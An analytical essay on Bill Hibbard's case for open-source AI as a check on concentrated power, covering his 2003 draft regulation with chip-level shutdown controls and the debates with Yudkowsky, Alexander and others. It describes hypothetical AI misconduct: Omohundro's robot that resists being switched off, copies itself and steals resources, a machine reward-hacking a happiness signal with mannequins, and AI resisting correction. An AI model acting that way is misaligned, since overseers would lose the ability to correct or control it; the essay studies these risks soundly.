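# Bill Hibbard's 2008 case for open-source AI against concentrated power

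## What had Bill Hibbard argued about AI and power before 2008?

Bill Hibbard is a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center who works on computer visualization and machine intelligence. In March 2008 he brought a five-page paper, "Open Source AI", to a workshop at AGI-08, a conference on artificial general intelligence (machines with abilities as broad as a person's). He argued that the design of superhuman AI should be open source, partly so that no small group could use it to take dictatorial control. Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, use, change and pass on. Hibbard had long given away his own code, and since 2001 he had been warning that intelligent machines could undo democracy.

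Hibbard's programs display scientific data. Vis5D turns the output of weather models into three-dimensional pictures that users can rotate and animate, Cave5D adapts it to virtual reality, and VisAD is a library of Java components for building similar tools. In *The Top Five Problems that Motivated My Work* (2004), he called Vis5D "probably the first open source visualization system". He wrote that users improved the programs themselves, and that institutions that would not give him money lent him programmers. By 2004 other groups had taken over development of all three.

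Free distribution also mattered to Hibbard politically. In a magazine column, *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?* (2003), he wrote that his workplace had turned into "a mini repressive state" as its founder passed from the scene. Putting his software on the internet gave him direct relations with users, which let him get around the people who wanted to hold him back. He thought the internet was doing the same on a larger scale, moving power toward people who had none.

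Hibbard summarized a draft of his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) in a 2001 column of the same name. He guessed that people would build intelligent machines within about 100 years. He expected the machines to live in network servers and to tend toward monopoly, because the value of a network grows with the square of the number of people on it. One or a few very large minds would then be in constant contact with everyone. He argued that fixed laws of conduct would not restrain such a mind, which he imagined as "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought safety had to come from the machine's goals, so he proposed machines that learn by reinforcement (from reward and penalty) and are rewarded for human happiness.

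### The equality argument

In the 2003 column, Hibbard began his political argument by observing that brains are "very democratically distributed among humans". The highest IQ on record is roughly double the average, whereas a truck, a building or a computer can be thousands of times the size of an average one. He argued that machines far more intelligent than people would end that rough equality, and with it the long trend toward social equality, unless the public intervened. He described the alternative as "totalitarian rule by a few".

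The IQ comparison is weak, since an IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, and a score of 200 does not represent twice as much of anything as a score of 100. Hibbard made a better argument in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). By then, computers had matched the chess skill that set Garry Kasparov apart from other people, but they were nowhere near matching the skills he shared with everyone. Hibbard concluded that the differences between people are mostly at the margins. Computers have since acquired many of those shared skills, especially language, but this does not weaken his point, which is about how little human minds differ from one another.

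He also measured a mind's power by the number of people it can know well. He put this at about 200 for a human, a figure he took from the biologist Deric Bownds, and saw no limit for a machine. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), a journal article published in January, two months before the workshop, Hibbard used Google as his example. The company's servers already held the search histories of hundreds of millions of users. Once the servers could converse, he thought, those histories would grow into detailed models of each person, and the machine could use these models instead of population statistics to predict elections and markets. A server that knew two billion people well would score ten million times higher than a human. The measure covers only the power that comes from predicting and influencing people, and Hibbard granted that no single number captures intelligence.

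Hibbard saw several ways that unequal intelligence could concentrate power. Some people already have nearly a million times the wealth of an average person, and he thought that if they could buy intelligence in proportion and live indefinitely, they would come to "essentially own and rule the world". Superior minds would also exclude ordinary people from important decisions, much as adults exclude children, and the law already gives people different rights and duties according to their mental capacity. He worried that a corporation might build a mind that valued only profit, or a government one that valued only military power, without the compassion that sometimes restrains human employees. Intelligent weapons would also let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers.

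Hibbard's argument is weakest where it links equal intelligence to equal rights. People were just as equal in intelligence under slavery and absolute monarchy, so rough equality cannot produce democracy by itself. Hibbard partly allowed for this in 2005 by naming a second cause, the social values and sense of obligation that evolution gave human beings. His point about weapons, which he made in only one sentence, may be his best argument. It doesn't depend on equal intelligence, only on the fact that rulers have always needed other people to fight for them.

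### The dispute with the Singularity Institute

How much the public could do about any of this depended on how much time it had. Hibbard adopted the writer Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity, in which people build machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines design still better ones, and the cycle repeats, causing an explosive rise in intelligence. A hard takeoff is a singularity too fast for the public and governments to react to, while a soft takeoff is gradual enough for them to respond.

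This difference recurred throughout Hibbard's argument in May 2003 with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SIAI had published guidelines for "Friendly AI", AI that stays benevolent as it grows more capable. On 9 May Hibbard replied with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He wrote that SIAI trusted researchers' good intentions, but the corporations and governments that paid for the largest machines would decide those machines' values. He saw the danger in five-billion-dollar computers, not the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks. Only an elected government backed by a strong public movement, he argued, could force the owners to protect everyone's interests.

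Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's research fellow, thought this was the wrong worry. "There is nothing to fight over," he wrote in his reply of 10 May 2003. He argued that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could equally give it fair ones. Building one without that knowledge would be suicide, whatever the builder had meant it to do. He was concerned with hard takeoff, and in effect might "write off as ordinary politics" programs that served powerful organizations but could not rapidly improve themselves.

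In his answer of 11 May 2003, Hibbard pointed out that officials already regulate nuclear power, and said that the essential algorithms would not stay secret from powerful organizations. Neither man really answered the other's argument. Yudkowsky assumed that nobody with the skill to control an AI would use it for something "so small and mean", but if skill and selfishness can go together, it still matters who controls the AI. Hibbard's remedy depends on a slow takeoff, and he acknowledged that regulation would be too late if the singularity came too quickly for government to act.

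In a message of 26 May 2003, Hibbard predicted that years or decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, because even a very capable mind needs experience before it can use its intelligence well. He considered three policies. Society could prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy wanted, but Hibbard thought this was technically impossible and politically unlikely. It could leave AI unregulated, the position he attributed to SIAI, but he thought this would almost certainly produce unsafe machines. The third option was to regulate AI. Hibbard rejected the objection that regulation would hobble honest projects and let outlaws win. He argued that outlaws would be hobbled by having to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could draw on far more money. He called countries that did not regulate AI "a disturbing problem". He also thought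 that regulating the research of 2003 would do more harm than good, because none of it came close to real intelligence.

Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds of a safe singularity. He said no advocate of AI regulation had yet been able to name one.

### The draft regulation

Hibbard began his message of 29 May 2003 by admitting that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement. He then proposed a rule for any machine that learns and can carry out at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine had to start out with a single reinforcement value, human happiness. Experts in human behavior would train an algorithm to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that N should be 10^15, which he hoped was low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. Harmless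 learning programs above the limit could get exemptions, subject to inspection.

Hibbard's strict version of enforcement allowed only a government project to build such machines. He compared it to the Manhattan Project and wanted competing designs inside it, with the National Academies overseeing the reviews. The looser version also allowed licensed outside projects, with inspectors embedded in the design teams and the burden of proof on the designers. Internationally, treaties would ban military use of the machines and set up bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

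Hibbard proposed finding illegal projects through controls on chips, since few factories make them. Every chip faster than N/M, with M at 1,000 or 10,000, could include a mechanism to detect when the chip was working in a large cluster on one tightly connected problem, and to shut it down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could ban open sale of chips above N/M and reserve them for inspected server centers. Police informers would find the illegal projects that these controls missed.

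Yudkowsky first objected that a drug, or vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces, would satisfy the happiness measure. The machine would seem to behave well until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins. In his reply of 30 May 2003, Hibbard said that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family, food, shelter and freedom, as a baby's pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Two years later he added that a superintelligence could hardly be worse than people at telling humans from dolls. This misses part of the objection, because a machine may be able to tell a mannequin from a person and still pursue the mannequin if it triggers the reward. Hibbard's best defense, which he added later, was that the machine should keep relearning what counts as a happy human from the general human consensus.

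The second objection was to the regulator. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May 2003 that "there is no divine right of democracy," and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard replied that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or SIAI. His reply made the alternative clear but did not show that Congress was competent.

### The limits against current chips

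Dividing 10^15 by 1,000 gives a limit of 10^12 operations per second for each chip, and dividing by 10,000 gives 10^11. Anyone using chips at the limit would need 1,000 or 10,000 of them to reach N, and a cluster that large would be hard to hide. Hibbard thought that the technology behind the steady growth in chip power would stop improving at about 10^12, and that this was plenty for pictures and sound in the home.

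The chips of 2026 are well past it. NVIDIA lists its Rubin data-center processor at 35 quadrillion operations per second for training in 4-bit arithmetic, 4 quadrillion in 16-bit and 33 trillion in 64-bit. CRN reported Apple's figure of 35 trillion operations per second for the A18 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 16 Pro. *Samsung updates 2nd tier Exynos Mobile Processor* (TechInsights, 2026) gives 19.6 trillion for the Exynos 1680, a cheaper phone chip.

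| Chip | Operations per second | Relative to N (10^15) | Relative to 10^12 per chip | Relative to 10^11 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin, 4-bit training | 3.5 × 10^16 | 35 times | 35,000 times | 350,000 times |
| NVIDIA Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 4 times | 4,000 times | 40,000 times |
| NVIDIA Rubin, 64-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | about 1/30 | 33 times | 330 times |
| Apple A18 Pro | 3.5 × 10^13 | about 1/29 | 35 times | 350 times |
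| Samsung Exynos 1680 | 1.96 × 10^13 | about 1/51 | about 20 times | about 200 times |

The iPhone's AI processor stayed at about 35 trillion operations for three generations, according to *What M6 Tells Us About A20* (MacRumors, 2026). Apple (2026) says the A20 Pro has double the AI processing power of its predecessor, which would bring it to roughly 70 trillion.

Hibbard did not say what kind of operation he meant. One Rubin processor exceeds the limit he set for a whole machine in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, but it would take about thirty to do so in 64-bit arithmetic. His limit per chip is now too low at any precision, and a ban on open sale above it would cover even mid-priced phones. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in a place like Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer that ran at 4 × 10^13 operations per second. A single Rubin now comes close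 to that speed in 64-bit arithmetic. He had foreseen that his numbers might be wrong, since his list of "wild cards" included human-level intelligence on a machine running at only 10^11 operations per second.

His limit, N, is also a speed, whereas a modern training compute threshold counts the total operations used to train a model. A machine running at 10^15 operations per second does about 3 × 10^22 in a year, so it would need more than 300 years to reach a total of, for example, 10^25. A speed limit applies to any learning machine faster than N, regardless of how its owner has used it so far, but it misses a large training run on slower hardware, which a limit on total operations would cover.

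### Control built into the chip

The enforcement plan is surprising given the column Hibbard had published earlier the same year. Much of that column attacked the Trusted Computing Platform Architecture (TCPA), a scheme for building copyright protection into computers. He compared it to the science-fiction idea of a government chip in everyone's head. To stop illegal copying, he argued, the scheme would have to control everything people said and heard online, which would give institutions much greater power over individuals. It also threatened free software, he said, because programmers would have to pay for a new certificate every time they changed their code. In the May draft, Hibbard repeated that he opposed TCPA, linked to the column, and in the next sentence proposed "something very much like TCPA" to police AI.

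Hibbard could defend the difference by pointing to the stakes. In the column he had objected to curbing free speech where only property was in danger, whereas an unsafe singularity would endanger lives. But his complaint about how such chips affect the balance between individuals and institutions applies whatever the reason for installing them. The strict version of the draft would have moved the fastest chips into certified centers and concentrated AI power about as far as possible by giving a single government project the only legal superhuman AI.

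Hibbard's safeguard was democratic control. He wrote that the institution that created the singularity would impose its own values on it, so that institution should be an elected government watched by an aggressive public movement. Yet the draft let only inspectors and reviewers see the designs and had no provision for publishing them. Hibbard also had little faith that secrecy would protect a project from the state. In his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he predicted that if SIAI built the first true AI, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who, by Hibbard's account, faced such a threat over his encryption work after a 1977 patent application. Hibbard added that researchers had since published so much cryptography that the government had largely given up trying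 to suppress it.

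## How does "Open Source AI" get from concentrated power to open design?

Hibbard presented "Open Source AI" at a workshop after the main AGI-08 conference at the University of Memphis. The preface to the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008), describes AGI-08 as the first international conference on the subject. The organizers felt that people who discussed the social effects of general AI often knew too little about the technical work, and they wanted the workshop to draw on the research just presented at the conference. The workshop's papers included Hugo de Garis's "The Artilect War", J. Storrs Hall's "Engineering Utopia", and one by David Hart and Ben Goertzel on OpenCog, an open-source AI project. Hibbard calls his own talk "AI Politics" in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running list of his writings and talks.

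In a talk at the workshop on 3 March, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and steal resources, because these would help it play more chess. Hibbard thought that people usually described the threat this way, as AI versus humanity. He wanted them to guard also against AI that let a small group of humans take dictatorial control over everyone else.

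Hibbard began *Open Source AI* by predicting that people would build machines far more intelligent than themselves during the twenty-first century. Under existing law, he wrote, this would bring "100% unemployment" and great wealth for the machines' owners, because the machines would do every job more efficiently than people. He repeated his warning that the rich would buy greater intelligence, and added that everyone else would be unable to understand the languages that the most intelligent humans and machines used. He expected most people to object and demand new laws, including limits on how AI was designed.

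### The argument from agency

An agent, in this argument, is a person who makes decisions on behalf of others, as an official does for citizens. Hibbard's reasoning has six steps:

1. Superhuman AI will take extreme expertise to design and large resources to build, so experts and powerful government and corporate leaders will control it.
2. It will affect humanity more profoundly than any earlier technology, so these people represent the interests of all humanity, "whether they like it or not".
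3. Anyone who acts for others may serve themselves instead, which Hibbard calls corruption. With stakes this high, the temptation will be intense.
4. Transparency, which lets people know the decisions and circumstances of those who act for them, is an essential tool against corruption.
5. Law and public opinion do not yet recognize AI's designers and managers as humanity's agents, and both need to change.
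6. Once they do, preventing corruption will require transparency, including an open-source design.

Affecting people does not seem to make someone their agent. A factory owner whose smoke drifts over a town may have to pay for the damage, but the owner does not represent the town. In Hibbard's own examples, voters choose officials and shareholders choose corporate leaders, whereas the public does not choose AI designers. Corporate leaders also already act for their shareholders, and a manager who uses AI to enrich shareholders at everyone else's expense is doing that job faithfully. The argument works better as a proposal that the law should create a duty to humanity. Hibbard could accept this, since he was asking for a change in the law, but he did not say whether the duty to humanity or the duty to shareholders should take priority when they conflict.

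Hibbard wrote more about temptation a year later in *Temptation*, a short paper that the AGI-09 workshop rejected. He read Google's motto, "Don't be evil", as an admission that the company's leaders faced temptation. They could use what they knew about their users for law enforcement, political marketing and social manipulation, and competition with other search companies might make this hard to resist. An army of robot soldiers might tempt a country's leaders to take over the government. He thought the biggest temptation would be for rich and powerful people to put their own minds into the largest artificial brains and dominate society for millions of years.

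These examples show how little an open design might reveal. People could read all of a robot soldier's code and still not know what order a general was about to give it. Hibbard defined transparency in terms of people's decisions and circumstances, but his conclusion is about a machine's design. A design includes some of those decisions, such as any values the builders wrote into it. It does not show who pays for the machine, who may use it or what they ask it to do. The code of a learning machine also leaves out most of what the machine has learned.

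Transparency is also possible without publication. Shareholders rely on auditors, courts can examine trade secrets in private, and Hibbard's own 2003 draft regulation relied on inspectors. The best reply is that inspectors may be tempted too, and so may anyone who inspects them. If the design is public, citizens can ask any expert they like. Hibbard came close to saying this when he wrote that open designs would reassure people that "experts they trust" had a part in the decisions.

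The paper leaves out most of what a legislator would need. Hibbard did not name a license or say whether builders would have to publish training data or learned parameters along with their code. He also did not say who would enforce the rule or when builders would have to publish, although a design published after the machine is running may come too late to prevent anything.

The argument about corruption requires only that people can read the design, so that they can check on their agents. An open source license also gives them the right to use the design, change it and pass it on, which lets someone else build the machine. One reason to grant that right would be that many owners of AI could keep one another in check, but Hibbard did not argue this.

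### Proof and public scrutiny

Hibbard also wanted an open design so that many people could search it for errors. He introduced this idea by discussing Yudkowsky's plan to design an AI together with a mathematical proof that it would stay friendly to humans however much it changed itself. In September 2006 the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued on his blog that nobody could prove this. By Hibbard's account, Legg proved that no one can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that the AI's intentions would stay friendly.

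Nintil's 2016 blog post *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* says that Legg's proof was not solid but does not explain where it failed. A commenter there thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of proving that an AI is powerful, and suggested assuming the AI is powerful and proving that it would then be safe.

Hibbard sided with Legg and added another argument. He wrote that intentions exist in a physical machine, so if you cannot prove that an AI will achieve a constraint on the physical world, you cannot prove that it will keep a constraint on its intentions. In 2005 Hibbard had made a different objection, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. It does not imply that the friendliness of a particular program is one of them, and Hibbard did not repeat the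 objection in 2008.

The 2008 inference does not hold either. The only physical assumption a programmer needs to prove what a program will do inside a computer is that the hardware carries out its instructions correctly. The programmer would need to know about weather, markets and other people to prove what will happen outside it. For example, someone can prove that a program sorts any list into alphabetical order without proving anything about what readers will do with the list. Likewise, a proof might show that a chess robot always picks the move it rates highest without showing whether it will win.

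Hibbard's point is stronger for a machine that can rebuild itself. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would last indefinitely, but an AI might eventually move to hardware of its own design. The proof would then have to cover the making of that hardware, which is an event in the physical world.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, distinguished more carefully between a machine's intentions, its actions and their consequences. He described the machine as a program that chooses its next action from the history of everything it has perceived and done. A rule of conduct sorts the possible histories into good and bad. Jilk applied Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. So no automatic test can determine, for every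 program, whether it will always act well. People may still be able to prove this for a particular program, and Jilk noted that the proof is easy for a machine that never acts.

Proofs about useful machines are much harder. Developers would need a new proof after each change to the code, and the proof for a machine that learns would have to allow for every possible history of perceptions. Better tools can reduce this labor, but they would not let developers guarantee outcomes, which Jilk thought would require a complete model of the physical world.

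Jilk also showed that a proof of good intentions might do little to guarantee good behavior. He imagined a component with only two outputs, one for choosing a good action and one for choosing a bad action. Engineers could easily prove that it always gives the first, but the rest of the machine would still determine what it did, which might be terrible. A rule such as "never kill a human" has a similar problem, since the machine needs a model of what killing is, and any list of methods will be incomplete. So Hibbard was wrong to conclude that nobody can prove anything about an AI's intentions, but he had good reason to doubt that such a proof would keep people safe.

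Hibbard's case for an open design still holds despite the mistake, because he wanted openness whether or not a proof was possible. If no proof was possible, he thought the next best approach was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. If there was one, publication would help people find errors in it and check that the design met its conditions. Proof-checking software can now catch a faulty step without the public's help, so outside readers are more useful for judging whether people would accept the proof's definition of "friendly".

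Omohundro's talk suggests that this scrutiny should come early. He argued that a machine that could foresee the effects of changing itself would protect its goals, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had. If he was right, mistakes in those goals would be much easier to fix before anyone ran the machine.

It is unclear how many people could check an open design. Hibbard called superhuman AI the most difficult challenge in human history, which suggests that few people would understand the design well. In his May 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky denied that government workers could look at an AI design and tell whether it was safe. An open design would at least let people outside government try, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone competent did.

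### Openness and politics

Hibbard expected the political debate about AI to be even more strenuous than the academic one, and thought it should be, given the stakes. He believed open designs would encourage cooperation in that debate and hoped politicians would listen to bodies such as the National Academies. On his list of writings, he quoted Stewart Brand's account of a talk that the geneticist Craig Venter gave on 25 February 2008, a week before the workshop. Venter wanted to prepare the public for coming changes and avoid the mistakes made with genetically modified crops. In Brand's account, too little transparency and regulation, and irrational opposition, had crippled that field. Hibbard wrote that the same logic applied to AI. The comparison supports telling the public early about a technology and regulating it, but gives little support for publishing designs that anyone may copy.

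Hibbard's evidence that open source makes people more cooperative came from his own experience. His fears before releasing Vis5D in 1989 never came true, and its users' generosity constantly surprised him. The mailing lists for his programs had "occasional foolishness but never any flame wars". He saw mistrust and technical problems among the users of a proprietary system in his department. He acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal, but said it had been strong enough to reshape his general political attitudes.

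Vis5D is reasonable evidence that strangers will help each other with free software when they all want it to work. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because people who wanted to look at weather data had little to gain by harming one another, and nobody could use Vis5D to seize power. Hibbard also compared communities built around his own programs with one in a workplace where he felt held back, so they differed in more than their licenses.

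Hibbard found SIAI's attitude to politics puzzling. He wrote that Yudkowsky, its long-time leader, had expressed contempt for public opinion, and cited his 2003 message about the "divine right of democracy". Yet Yudkowsky also held that AI would bring disaster unless its designers followed strict constraints. Hibbard asked who would enforce these constraints if government did not. He wondered whether SIAI meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments or richer competitors could act. In 2005 he had already concluded that SIAI's advice to ignore politics left it only one option, to build AI first. He did not think SIAI could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense.

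Yudkowsky had partly answered the question about enforcement in his 2003 reply to Hibbard. He saw no chance of forcing friendly AI on a builder who opposed it, and he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe if its researchers did not understand the problem deeply. This explains why he did not turn to government, but his reply offers no protection from the incompetent builders he feared most.

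Hibbard acknowledged that SIAI was changing. Goertzel had become its director of research in early 2007, and under him it was sponsoring OpenCog.

### The cautions

In a section called "Cautions", Hibbard raised the main objection to his own proposal, that an open design may enable malicious and incompetent people to build harmful AI. He answered that benign and competent people would outcompete them, and that "good guy" AIs would work to prevent "bad guy" ones. He thought AI would probably appear first in a liberal democracy, because those countries led in science and technology. A broad public movement would then have to make sure the government used AI for everyone's benefit.

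Hibbard thought there would be plenty of time for all of this. He expected gradual progress up to human-level AI, with voice interfaces and household robots that would get people thinking about what was coming. He also repeated his earlier prediction that machines would then need years or even decades of learning before the singularity. One weakness is that people can copy a trained machine, so only the first has to spend that long learning. Hibbard added, without giving evidence, that many politicians already knew about the singularity but avoided the subject for fear of alienating voters.

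Given this time, he wrote, democratic governments would win a race to the singularity based on an open-source design, because they controlled far more technological resources than any other institution. The resource assumption matters more when the design is open. If everyone has the design, a government can't stay ahead by keeping it secret, so it needs more computers, better staff or a head start. Some of Hibbard's conclusions depend on this assumption and others do not:

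| Hibbard's conclusion | Depends on democratic governments having the most resources? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An open design discourages corruption | No | The design reveals enough about what the owners are doing |
| Many readers will find errors | No | Competent people read it in time |
| Open designs encourage political cooperation | No | The public trusts the experts who read them |
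| Benign builders will outcompete malicious ones | Yes | The governments with the resources act for their citizens |
| Benign AIs will stop harmful ones | Yes | Defense works even against a much smaller attacker |
| Democracies will win the race to the singularity | Yes | Takeoff is slow |

The assumption fits badly with the rest of the paper. Hibbard began with the concern that powerful government and corporate leaders would be tempted to serve themselves, but his answer to misuse gives a government the most powerful AI. He relied on the public movement to keep that government honest. He had also predicted that the US government would take over a successful AI project and silence its staff, which is hard to reconcile with a government that wins the race using an open design.

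Hibbard then accepted that humanity had arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but he thought the people who control AI have different incentives. Weapons can only kill and harm, so an elite that used them would lose productive capacity and legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would keep its productive capacity and gain power. He added that AI can help its owners prevent others from developing AI, which is much less true of weapons.

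The contrast in incentives is persuasive, although governments have also gained power by threatening to use nuclear weapons. But people keep weapons designs secret mainly to stop outsiders from building the weapons, and some outsiders don't care about productive capacity or legitimacy. Hibbard's comparison gives no reason to think that such people would be harmless with AI. He also assumed that an elite with superintelligent AI "will not behave stupidly", which leaves out the accidents that worried Yudkowsky.

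In Hibbard's argument, the ability to stop others from building AI is both the danger and the protection against misuse. An elite could use it to make its rule permanent, while a democratic government would need it to stop malicious people from using the published design. Publishing the design would not determine which of them had this ability, because by Hibbard's own reasoning it would go to whoever had the most resources.

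## How did Hibbard answer the misuse objection, and does openness fit with regulation?

In 2012 Hibbard debated the dangers of AI with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, in a published exchange of letters. Hibbard distinguished a technical risk, that AI escapes human control, from a political risk, that AI lets a small group dominate everyone else. He thought the political problem was harder. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to learn what people value, and he was more afraid of one that understood its wealthy owners' values and served only them.

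Muehlhauser replied that a machine may understand human values without being motivated to act on them. Hibbard answered that every reasonable person wants humanity to survive, so a goal based on human values would rule out extinction. Such a goal helps only if someone knows how to give it to a machine, which Muehlhauser doubted. Hibbard admitted he had no proof of a solution. Their disagreement matters for openness because a published design is more dangerous if even a well-meaning builder may lose control of the machine.

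Hibbard's old quarrel with the institute had cooled by then. According to his list of writings, the institute gave him a prize for a safety paper in December 2012, and he became one of its research associates the same month.

### From how AI works to what it is for

Hibbard was cautious at first about how much transparency to demand. In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015), he accepted that companies such as Google had valid reasons for keeping secrets and asked for a balance between their interests and the public's.

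Hibbard asked for more openness on 11 March 2016, when he, Goertzel and three others published *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted the public to know "what AI is used for and how it works". The demand to know what AI is used for filled a gap in the 2008 paper, whose conclusion covered only a machine's design. They predicted that companies would slip advertising and political messages into conversations with AI, and argued that people could resist this if they knew about it. They also argued that knowledge of military uses might build pressure for treaties like those against biological and chemical weapons. The accompanying petition made the same demand for transparency but did not propose a law. Hibbard told the petition's mailing list that month that the group hoped only to show that the public wanted transparency.

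### Alexander's objection

Some readers objected that open-source AI would help malicious or careless people build dangerous machines. Hibbard pointed to Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay about the launch of OpenAI, as an example of this objection. OpenAI's founders planned to give their work away, and one of them, Sam Altman, expected that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor. Hibbard had given a similar answer in 2008.

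Alexander thought carelessness was a bigger danger than malice. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join his team. If Dr. Good publishes his results, that advantage disappears, because Dr. Amoral, or anyone else willing to skip the tests, can download the design and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

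Alexander thought the danger would be greatest in a hard takeoff, and he also stressed the "control problem". Programs rarely do what their authors want the first time. Google can patch a dangerous error in its maps, but a machine more powerful than its makers might resist being patched. He accepted that openness would stop a sole owner of AI from gaining too much power if progress was slow and control was easy.

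Alexander did not think that benefit was worth the risk of extinction. He pointed out that software costs almost nothing to copy, and that governments break up companies that grow too strong or pass "a complicated regulation" against abuses. If someone with AI could defeat the US military before the government noticed, he argued, that would be a hard takeoff, and nobody should be giving the research away. This is a reasonable answer to fears about a company, but it does not help much if the danger is the government itself, which was one of Hibbard's fears from the beginning.

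OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also worried about a hard takeoff. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he feared that open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" build an unsafe AI. Hibbard's reply to Alexander was largely about such hardware.

### Hibbard's reply

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 March 2016, Hibbard argued that only a few institutions would have enough computing power to build the first human-level AI. He thought the winner would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so its power could not suddenly explode. He also repeated his earlier point that a machine needs time to learn about the world.

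He also argued from biology. Across a ten-thousandfold range of mammal brain sizes, the number of links it takes to cross the brain's network stays at about 2.6, because neurons in larger brains have more connections. If artificial brains work the same way, each added neuron will make further growth take more resources. This gives some reason to expect a slower takeoff, though it does not show how much slower. The point about efficiency is weaker, because a project can be more efficient than its rivals and still have enormous room to improve.

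Hibbard thought open source might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral, but that governments could detect and stop them if the public demanded it. He expected secret projects to be hard to hide because they would need large computers, and because AI would be good at finding other AI.

This answer works better against Dr. Evil than against Dr. Amoral, who doesn't need to hide. Dr. Amoral could publish his design, obey every disclosure rule and still run the machine before anyone had tested it. A government would need the power to forbid a dangerous project even if it was open. Hibbard also left out the control problem, although Alexander had devoted a whole section to it.

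Hibbard disagreed with Alexander's view that a slow takeoff would produce many AIs of roughly equal power. He expected a few large ones, because the first would be expensive and its earnings would then buy still more intelligence. He therefore wanted open source to help the public watch those few owners, while Altman was counting on it to spread power among many.

Hibbard's answer to the misuse objection and his warning about concentrated power both depend on AI needing very large computers. If it does, a criminal can do little with a published design, and a few institutions will dominate. If AI becomes cheap to build, criminals can misuse it more easily, but a few institutions will find it harder to dominate.

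Alexander had trusted government to regulate abuses. Hibbard answered that AI is so complex that regulation would be prone to capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee, but that an informed public could prevent this. He cited Volkswagen as an example of what secrecy permits. The company misrepresented what its emissions software did, and could do so because the code was a trade secret.

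Volkswagen is a good example of why people should not take a company's word for what its software does. But a company can also publish one program and install another. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road, so the case supports inspection at least as much as publication.

Hibbard's best point was to ask how anyone knows that Dr. Good, Alexander's hero, really is good. Alexander's argument for secrecy works only if the team that keeps the secrets is also the careful one, and the public has no way to check whether it is.

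### Sharing and racing

Four years before this exchange, Goertzel and Joel Pitt had made a more tentative case for openness in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" and pointed out that secrecy does not keep a design safe from bad people, since an outsider may seize it or a member may defect with it. They acknowledged that terrorists might copy an open project, but observed that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in public. They thought this was because people who join such groups seldom have the skill to turn knowledge into working technology. That may be less reassuring for AI than for other technologies, because a capable AI could supply the missing skill.

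Goertzel and Pitt did not claim to have proved that openness was safer. Goertzel was more confident in a March 2016 post on his blog, *The Multiverse According to Ben*. He compared building general AI to writing the core of an operating system, the kind of subtle technical job that open-source programmers do well.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguished between kinds of openness that Hibbard usually demanded together. Publishing source code and scientific results makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AI, but it may also narrow the gap between competitors. A developer with a long lead can slow down to work on safety, while one with close rivals may be overtaken if it accepts any delay. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably beneficial, and he favored letting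 outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans.

On this analysis, Hibbard's demand to know AI's purpose is safer than his demand to know how it works. Hibbard and his co-authors considered races between competitors in their 2016 article, but they expected transparency to help because the public would see competitors taking risks and could step in. That would work only if the public acted faster than the competitors.

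### Openness with inspection

In his message to the mailing list, Hibbard speculated that AI transparency would be "a matter of scale", as it is with weapons and financial institutions. He suggested there could be monitoring or inspection that depended on computing power. He described his political instincts as somewhat libertarian but had come to believe that a fully libertarian approach to AI would be a disaster for humanity.

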